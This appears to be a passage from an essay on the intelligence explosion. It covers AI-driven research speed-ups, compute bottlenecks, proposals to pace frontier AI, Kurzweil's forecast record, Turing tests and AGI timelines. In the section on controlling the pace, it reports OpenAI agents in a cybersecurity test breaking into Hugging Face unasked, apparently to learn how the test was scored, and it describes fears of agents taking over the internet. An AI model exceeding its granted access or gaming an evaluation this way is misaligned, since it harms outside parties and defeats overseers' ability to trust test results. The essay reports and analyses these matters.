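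Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up progress significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

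AI is therefore probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the size of the speedup is uncertain, and Google's finding is a reason not to assume that AI is speeding up research everywhere. A single speedup also cannot show whether the pace will keep rising, for the reasons Ord gives about finite data.

### The compute bottleneck

More AI researchers help little if they lack the chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They start from Jones's equation, but replace the number of researchers with a combined research effort, F:

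dA/dt = θA^(1−β) F^λ

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ sets the general pace. K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight of experiments in research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ = 1, the second equation becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

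The first three columns of results show how much research effort rises when AI multiplies labour but computing power for experiments stays the same, assuming experiments and labour have equal weight.

| Elasticity, σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |
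| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | Half of λ exceeds β |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | λ exceeds β |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research effort. Runaway growth would then require ideas to get easier to find as research goes on, in which case human researchers alone could produce it. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for runaway growth is the same as in the earlier models, which ignored experiments.

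They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek reacted to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will buy more computing per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of human researchers, w is their pay and r is the price of computing. The resulting elasticity was 2.58, which means that when computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses about 380 times as much of it per researcher. At that elasticity, labour and computing would be easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

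Whitfill and Wu then counted only experiments close to the size of a company's best model, which the company may need because methods that work in a small model can fail in a large one. They estimated the number of such tests by dividing the company's research computing by the computing needed to train its leading model. If both grow 100-fold, the company can run no more full-scale tests than before. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra tests.

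The estimates disagree because one uses the price of computing, which fell, and the other uses the price of a full-scale test, which rose. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the price of computing fell, companies were switching to it from labour, so the two are substitutes. If the price of each test rose faster than wages, companies were paying more because they couldn't do without tests, so tests and labour are complements.

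Neither version is clearly right. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. The second depends on much weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training computing, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption held the number of full-scale tests constant, so the estimate could reflect only changes in staff numbers. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Both versions also rest on just 27 observations, from a time when nearly all the researchers were human.

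AI might ease the bottleneck by learning more from small tests. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from a run one thousandth the size, they can do 1,000 tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. A fixed advantage doesn't change the elasticity or the conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions would steadily increase the number of useful tests. More efficient training methods don't help in the same way, because they reduce the compute needed for the test and for the leading model by the same proportion.

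OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing is already scarce. The company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips assigned to them fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent, so researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its supply of computing had grown too, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

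Experiments also compete with other uses of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes separate bottlenecks for experiments, running AI researchers and training the final model. A company with a fixed number of chips can run more AI researchers only by taking chips from the other two uses or by making its software more efficient.

### What a doubled pace would require

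Ramez Naam bases his case against a runaway on diminishing returns. Huxiu, starting from DeepMind's figures, also argues that each gain needs more experiments than the last, and adds other obstacles. Training runs take months, new data centres take years, and open-ended research has no automatic check on whether an idea is good. An AI that grades itself on a substitute measure may learn to exploit the measure instead of improving.

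Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, answers that a doubled pace is already evidence against a tight bottleneck. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. In her estimate, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double progress, for three reasons:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more training computing. If only software speeds up, it has to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The higher figure applies if the two used to contribute equally, and the lower one if software contributed two thirds.
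2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, a speed-up in software requires the square of that speed-up in labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses a range of two to three for software, which means four to nine for labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the required speed-up of labour may have reached about ten.

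Anthropic's staff informally report an approximately 12-fold speed-up from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. She compares the speed-up to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Employing ten times as many staff would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate.

Her argument is strongest against the strictest form of the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make software advance 2.5 times as fast unless computing for experiments also grew faster than before. But the estimate of ten assumes an elasticity of 1, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish. It also relies on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, and METR has not made its reasons public. The staff reports are weak support, since employees cannot observe how long their work would have taken without AI.

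A 12-fold speed-up would also require AI to speed up nearly all of a researcher's former work. If a tenth of the former working time went on tasks that AI could not speed up, the total speed-up could never exceed tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with people still steering 88 percent of code changes, unless the steering takes only minutes or Anthropic is well ahead of Google. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI increases the amount of AI research that a given amount of computing can supply and, separately, reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters most while those human tasks delay the rest of the research. In the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, they seemed to include finding good ideas and judging results.

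Keeping up a doubled pace is harder than reaching it. Suppose the ratio λ/β is 1, close to the estimate for OpenAI. Research effort then has to grow as fast as software efficiency, which used to triple every year. If software now advances 2.5 times as fast, its efficiency grows about 16-fold a year, and research effort has to do the same. More efficient software lets the same chips run 16 times as many AI researchers, and if computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, AI labour grows about 39-fold. Computing for experiments grows only 2.5-fold. If AI labour and computing for experiments matter equally and σ is 1, research effort grows about tenfold, which is too little, and progress slows again. If the ratio is 2, effort only has to grow fourfold, so progress keeps getting faster.

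## Whether people could control the pace

A company that finds its progress has doubled can still decide to slow down. It is less clear that people in general could, and writers who call technological growth "uncontrollable" mean different things by the word.

Some people who say technological growth could become uncontrollable mean that technology will change too fast for people to understand. People might still be able to stop it, since a government that couldn't follow the research in a data centre could cut off the electricity. Others mean that competition will keep people from stopping. Two companies may both want to slow down but carry on because whichever slowed down alone would lose customers. They could face this problem even if their machines did what they were told. A third group expects the machines doing the research to ignore human direction, which could happen even if progress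 were slow.

Vinge's 1993 essay contains all three ideas. He expected superhuman minds to make people's models of the future useless. He thought even frightened governments could not stop their development, because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only let somebody else get them first. He also predicted that soon after such minds appeared, "the human era will be ended", a line Hutter quotes at the start of his paper.

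### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the accelerating technology. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the singularity as "a merger of our bodies and minds with our technology", after which the world will "still be human". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Celebrating the 10 Year Anniversary of book The Singularity Is Near* (2015) repeats the passage and calls this vision the "polar opposite" of the one that Vinge, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom describe.

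The contrast is less sharp than that, because very close links between people and computers were one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. The two men disagree mainly about whether the result would still count as human. In a longer version of the passage, which Kurzweil's website reprints in *celebrating: 15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* (2020), Kurzweil explains that the drive to extend our physical and mental reach beyond current limits is what stays human. By that standard, almost anything people turned into would be human as long as it kept extending its reach.

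Kurzweil's 2001 essay already lists the merger of biological and machine intelligence among the consequences of the singularity, although it sounds more alarming because it calls the singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history". In his 2005 book, technology becomes too fast to understand only for people who have not enhanced themselves.

Hutter thinks this escape is only temporary, since the brain itself cannot grow. If the artificial part of a person's mind starts out equal to the brain and doubles every year, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years. Hutter concludes that the biological part would eventually become superfluous. Kurzweil's billion-fold threshold for 2045 implies much the same.

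Whether the person survives this change is partly a question about personal identity. Control depends more on whether the artificial part keeps the person's goals, which merging does not guarantee. Hutter expects people to choose the first goals of intelligent machines, but he writes that "ultimately we will lose control" because the machines will build further machines and competition will favour those that seek resources. Merged people would also have as much reason to compete with one another as ordinary people do.

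### The Asilomar precedent

In *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, a December 2014 essay for *Time*, Kurzweil replied to warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk. He argued that films show one or two groups fighting over "the AI", but that one or two billion people were already using it. He therefore expected conflicts between groups of people, each using AI.

His main evidence that people can manage such a technology was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. He wrote that the resulting guidelines had worked very well, with no significant accidents or deliberate harm in 39 years. He expected AI to reach human level by 2029, which he thought left enough time to develop ethical standards. He also suggested encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use, but thought better government and social institutions were the most important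 protection.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain a promising field without ruining it. It also supports the case for slowing down more strongly than Kurzweil suggests in his essay, because biologists had voluntarily suspended some of the experiments before the conference. But it was an easier case, since most of the researchers worked at universities and had little to lose commercially. Modified bacteria also did not help design their successors, so the guidelines did not have to keep pace with a self-accelerating process.

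The fact that billions of people use AI is a weaker argument that its pace can't be controlled, because a few companies train the leading models and decide how fast to train the next ones. Safeguards against unauthorised users do little when the AI system itself is the problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the incident as one of two reasons to slow AI development. His other reason was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

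Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. He bases the date on little more than the speed of recent progress. The incident itself is better evidence, because it shows that agents can already pursue aims nobody gave them, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Giving control away

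The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the singularity a distraction. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he granted that it might be possible in principle, but thought a different disaster was much closer, because people were about to hand control of their affairs to machines that could not think.

Dennett argued that the "real danger" was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". People would cede it gradually, he argued, because each step makes sense. Nobody does long sums on paper when a calculator is at hand, and satellite navigation finds the way better than most drivers can. Once a diagnostic system is more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it is "asking for a malpractice suit". Dennett saw no harm in this as long as people remembered the machines' limits and kept up their own skills, but he expected both to be difficult.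 People have overestimated what computers understand since the simple chat programs of decades ago.

Dennett's argument doesn't depend on the machines being "clueless," which is a poor description of systems that prove famous theorems. A company whose engineers check every line of AI-written code may fall behind one whose engineers don't. Researchers could likewise hand over the work of improving AI in small steps, without ever deciding to give up control, and each step would be more tempting as the machines got better. Dennett therefore describes one way runaway growth could begin, even though he meant to turn attention away from it.

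### Obstacles of will

Chalmers's article lists obstacles to a singularity, which Hutter summarises in three groups:

- **Structural obstacles** include limits on intelligence, diminishing returns, a process that never takes off, and "local maxima", designs that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist.
- **Correlation obstacles** arise if the ability that grows does not bring other important abilities with it.
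- **Manifestation obstacles** stop a singularity that could otherwise happen. They are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

Of the possible obstacles to a singularity, only disinclination and active prevention are matters of choice. Chalmers and Hutter both think disinclination is the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one. Hutter thinks resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult but not impossible, and gives the slow negotiations over climate change as an example. He thinks preventing faster computers would be even harder than preventing research on human-level AI. He adds that a singularity might already be unavoidable, just as a spaceship near a black hole might be able to escape in principle but lack the engines to do it.

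The comparison with climate change only partly holds. Nearly everyone contributes to emissions, while slowing frontier AI would at first need the agreement of only a few companies and governments. But a country might expect better AI to give it a decisive lead over its rivals, which it would not expect from burning more coal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that none of this is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

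Public opinion has moved towards wanting slower AI development. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

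The poll shows that many Americans dislike the pace, but it doesn't show what they would give up to change it. Chalmers and Hutter's obstacle also depends on the motives of the people who build AI and of those who could stop them, and those motives are mixed. Amodei wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can build it safely.

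### What a limit would do

Ord gives several reasons why self-improving AI might need restrictions. It would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. One AI system with bad goals could corrupt all its successors, and a company a few months ahead could gain an overwhelming lead. He mentions careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on some methods as possible restrictions. He also proposes that companies report their generation times, as a further form of monitoring.

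A monthly limit on capability gains would require an agreed scale for measuring them. Suppose a regulator allowed gains of 10 percent a month. A chess program rated 3,000 Elo could then gain 300 points, which would multiply its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 5.6. If the regulator measured those odds instead, the same limit would allow a gain of only about 17 points.

Waiting periods avoid this problem because enforcing them requires only a calendar. Amodei proposes a period after training during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. This would set a minimum generation time, and by Ord's theorem any minimum, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite at a finite date. But a short wait would still permit enormous growth. The next table assumes that each generation doubles capability, and that everything except the wait takes no time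 (middle columns) or 180 days (last column).

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Largest gain in a year | Increase in a 180-day generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold | 8 percent |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold | 33 percent |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold | 50 percent |

The last column overstates the delay, because older models can continue the research during the wait. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a company that waits 14 days still makes as much progress with the old model as it would have made in seven days with the new one.

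### What governments and companies had adopted

Anthropic chose the shortest of these periods, committing on 30 November 2026 to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but says the company may lengthen its own wait over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations, so the waits would add at most 84 days.

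Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. The pause is temporary, and the company can end it when it likes.

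Monitoring has spread further. Anthropic has given METR employee-like access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." California's 2025 law, SB 53, goes further on monitoring by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit the pace of development.

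| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, the voluntary White House accord, and reporting duties in California |
| Limits on monthly capability gains | Not part of Anthropic's commitments, the accord or SB 53 |
| Pauses | Anthropic's training delay, release pause and 14-day wait, all voluntary |
| Reports of generation times | Not part of Anthropic's commitments, the accord or SB 53 |

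Amodei wants legislation to go further than voluntary pauses and block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He also notes that some agreements between companies to limit their pace would be legally difficult without government support. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give its accord legal force.

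Until a law applies to everyone, each company that slows down has to trust its rivals not to use the time to overtake it. Amodei hopes that a leading company can draw the others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Companies are most likely to follow a leader's example when doing so requires little sacrifice, which may be why they have been quicker to adopt outside evaluators than delays.

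## The record of singularity forecasts

How soon governments would need such limits depends on when very capable AI arrives. People have been forecasting its arrival since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

The early forecasts were far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists several. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a person could within 20 years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, and in 1988 Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would arrive by about 2010. The site leaves out forecasts that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters get AI right. Kurzweil's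 record is more informative because he published hundreds of dated predictions and other people have graded them.

### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded the ones for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

| Kurzweil's grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
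| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partly correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The top two rows make up the 86 percent that he often quotes. He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He argues that he made his predictions for decades, not single years, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. In a film he made, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He says he would lose a bet in that case, but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

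That is a fair way to judge a general outlook, but not specific dates. Kurzweil also told Fortune (2017) that 78 percent of the predictions were right "exactly to the year", which is hard to reconcile with his defence that they were for decades. Many of them also describe the world in 2009, so they count as correct even if they came true years earlier.

The near misses add only eight percentage points to his score. He was more generous in what he accepted as entirely correct. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included clip-on music players and jackets with gadget pockets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and MP3 players as portable computers.

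### What independent graders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009. As he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Only one of the nine rated all 172. A second group graded the statements through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

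In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. He asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, so that temporary changes during the pandemic would not count.

| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
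| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

About half of the ratings for the 2019 predictions were "false", the lowest on the scale. Predicting 20 years ahead was harder than predicting ten years ahead.

Some of the gap between these scores and Kurzweil's comes from how people divide the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier assessment in which Kurzweil found only 108 predictions in the book and counted 102 of them, or 94 percent, as entirely or essentially correct. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can raise or lower a score. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first claim false and the second true, so the failed prediction counted as one failure and one success.

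The graders also applied different standards. One reader, who counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was right, gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent on predictions for which Armstrong had given him more than 50 percent. Kurzweil tends to call a technology common once people can buy it, while his graders expected to see it in ordinary use. Some graders may also not have known about products that already existed.

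Most of the gap must come from what each side accepted as a prediction coming true, because deadlines and doubtful cases are not enough to explain it. Kurzweil's own score is still 78 percent without the near misses. The score from Armstrong's nine volunteers would rise only to 54 percent if every undecided rating went in Kurzweil's favour.

Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His judgement about chance is plausible, but nobody knows how to calculate a chance score for such varied claims. Some of the predictions were easy, and many depended on computers getting cheaper, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. A better test would compare the predictions with what other people predicted in 1999, which neither grading did.

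### Hits and misses by subject

Kurzweil has done best on computing and AI. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. Kurzweil, writing in the 1980s, predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also correctly predicted, when few people expected it, that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. Speech recognition and translation apps also came into ordinary use, though later than he had predicted. He has acknowledged that he was wrong to predict self-driving cars by 2009.

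His forecasts about new kinds of hardware have been less accurate. Chips made of carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon by 2019, and computing power per dollar has fallen further and further behind his formula. The 34 graders were unanimous on only five statements, which they marked false. All five were about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and artificial touch realistic enough to convince anyone.

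In 2002 Kurzweil wrote that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections. He called this a conservative expectation. The period ends in 2027, and no such scanner is in use. In 2010 he argued that medicine had become an information technology because researchers could design treatments on computers and test them in simulators. But new drugs still need years of trials in patients.

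His social predictions had mixed results. The graders gave their highest marks to the predictions that an underclass would still exist in 2019 and that privacy would still be a major political issue. They marked down his prediction that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. The pandemic caused both to happen in 2020, using technology that had been available for years. He had been roughly right about what the technology could do, but had overestimated people's willingness to use it.

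No one published separate scores for each subject, so this pattern rests on examples and the impressions of readers who went through the lists. If the pattern holds, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI deserves more trust than his forecast that people will merge with machines, because merging depends on medicine and nanotechnology.

### The wager on 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029. In 2002 he made a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by then. According to Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, the stakes of $20,000 go to a charity of the winner's choosing. Kurzweil set out the terms in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002):

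1. Three judges each interview four candidates, three people and one computer, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews.
2. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

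The ranking is strict enough that even a computer indistinguishable from a person would sometimes fail by chance, as any of the people might. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

Kapor argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, and so cannot have human experiences. He thought most knowledge of such experiences is tacit and never written down, so a machine could not learn it from books. A clever judge could therefore expose the machine by asking about these experiences. Kurzweil replied that language can express all of human thought, and that a machine could not pass a well-designed test through tricks alone, without fully human intelligence.

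### Recent Turing tests

In several recent experiments, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system and then had to say which was the person. If judges cannot tell the two apart, they should choose the AI about half the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time in five-minute games. The model had instructions to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, judges picked it 36 percent of the time. In fifteen-minute games, they picked GPT-5, with the same persona, 59 percent of the time. Judges were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, in only 17 percent of the longer games.

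Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with the older GPT-4-Turbo in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Their games had no time limit, and judges identified the computer in 36 of 37. They also ran the game that Turing used as a comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and the men fooled the judges in 21 of 37 games. They suggest that short time limits may explain why other experiments favoured the machines.

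A Finnish experiment makes that explanation less likely. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written form. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect identifications, and were undecided in three games. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right.

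| Experiment | Model | Length of game | How often judges took the AI for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | Up to 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 3% |
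| Terms of the wager | Not yet held | 2 hours per candidate | At least two of three judges must take it for a person |

The choice of model and its instructions probably explain more of the difference than time does. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, which may have helped judges identify it. They also found no significant link between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy.

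These experiments are still much easier than the wager. The Finnish judges asked only about five questions per game, and each judge was also answering another judge's questions. Two hours with one candidate would leave far more room for contradictions. A committee that includes Kapor, or someone representing him, will also choose the wager's judges. However, none of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

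The results also give mixed support to Kapor's argument about experience. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because people have written so much about such experiences. However, Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

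The wager appears to be still open, since its page lists no winner. Either bettor can call for a test session before the 2029 deadline if he pays for it. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims.

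Even if Kurzweil wins, the test may not show that a machine has reached human-level intelligence. Only 12 percent of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the best clues that a candidate was human. To pass, an AI that can prove famous theorems would have to hide that ability. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures how human a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. A system could do all of a scientist's work and still fail because it sounded odd.

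### What current forecasters expect

Most forecasters now give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full breadth of human mental abilities, but they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity.

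His co-founder Shane Legg, who also devised the Legg–Hutter measure, uses a lower bar called "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) describes the 65% figure as provisional.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a more demanding milestone, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

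| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil | AI at human level | By 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
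| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Much of the roughly 20-year gap comes from the word "every". Suppose there were 100 occupations, and AI had a 99 percent chance of mastering each one by a certain date. If the chances were independent, AI would have only a 37 percent chance of mastering all of them by then. In reality the chances are closely linked, so the effect is smaller, but a single occupation that is hard to automate could still delay the milestone for years.

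Small differences in a question's wording also affect forecasts. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks about the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor. More than a year ago, participants gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. For a similar question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds that an AI will pass before 2030.

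Differing definitions only partly explain the gap between the forecasts. Rediscovering general relativity seems at least as hard as most professional work, yet Hassabis expects AI to be able to do it about two decades before the panel's date. He and Legg see unreleased models but also work for a company that sells AI. The panel gave its answers in April and May, before the mathematical results and the evidence of faster AI research, so its dates may already be too late.

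In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The end of that range is close to 2029, Kurzweil's date for AI that matches people, but surpassing people is harder. If AI matched people in 2029 and took three more years to surpass them, Vinge's forecast would be wrong even though Kurzweil's was right.

### What success in 2029 would prove

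Human-level AI would not by itself confirm the rest of the singularity forecast. In his argument for the wager, Kurzweil writes that a computer at human level "will necessarily soar past it" because electronic circuits are millions of times faster than the brain's and machines can share what they learn instantly. These are good reasons to expect machines to overtake people at many tasks, but they don't show that each improvement would make the next one come sooner.

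Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and that, if it does, runaway growth has a 20 percent chance of following within five years. The chance of both is 10 percent. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the chance of runaway growth rises only to 20 percent. The forecaster would have been right about the first step, but that would be little evidence that runaway growth will follow.

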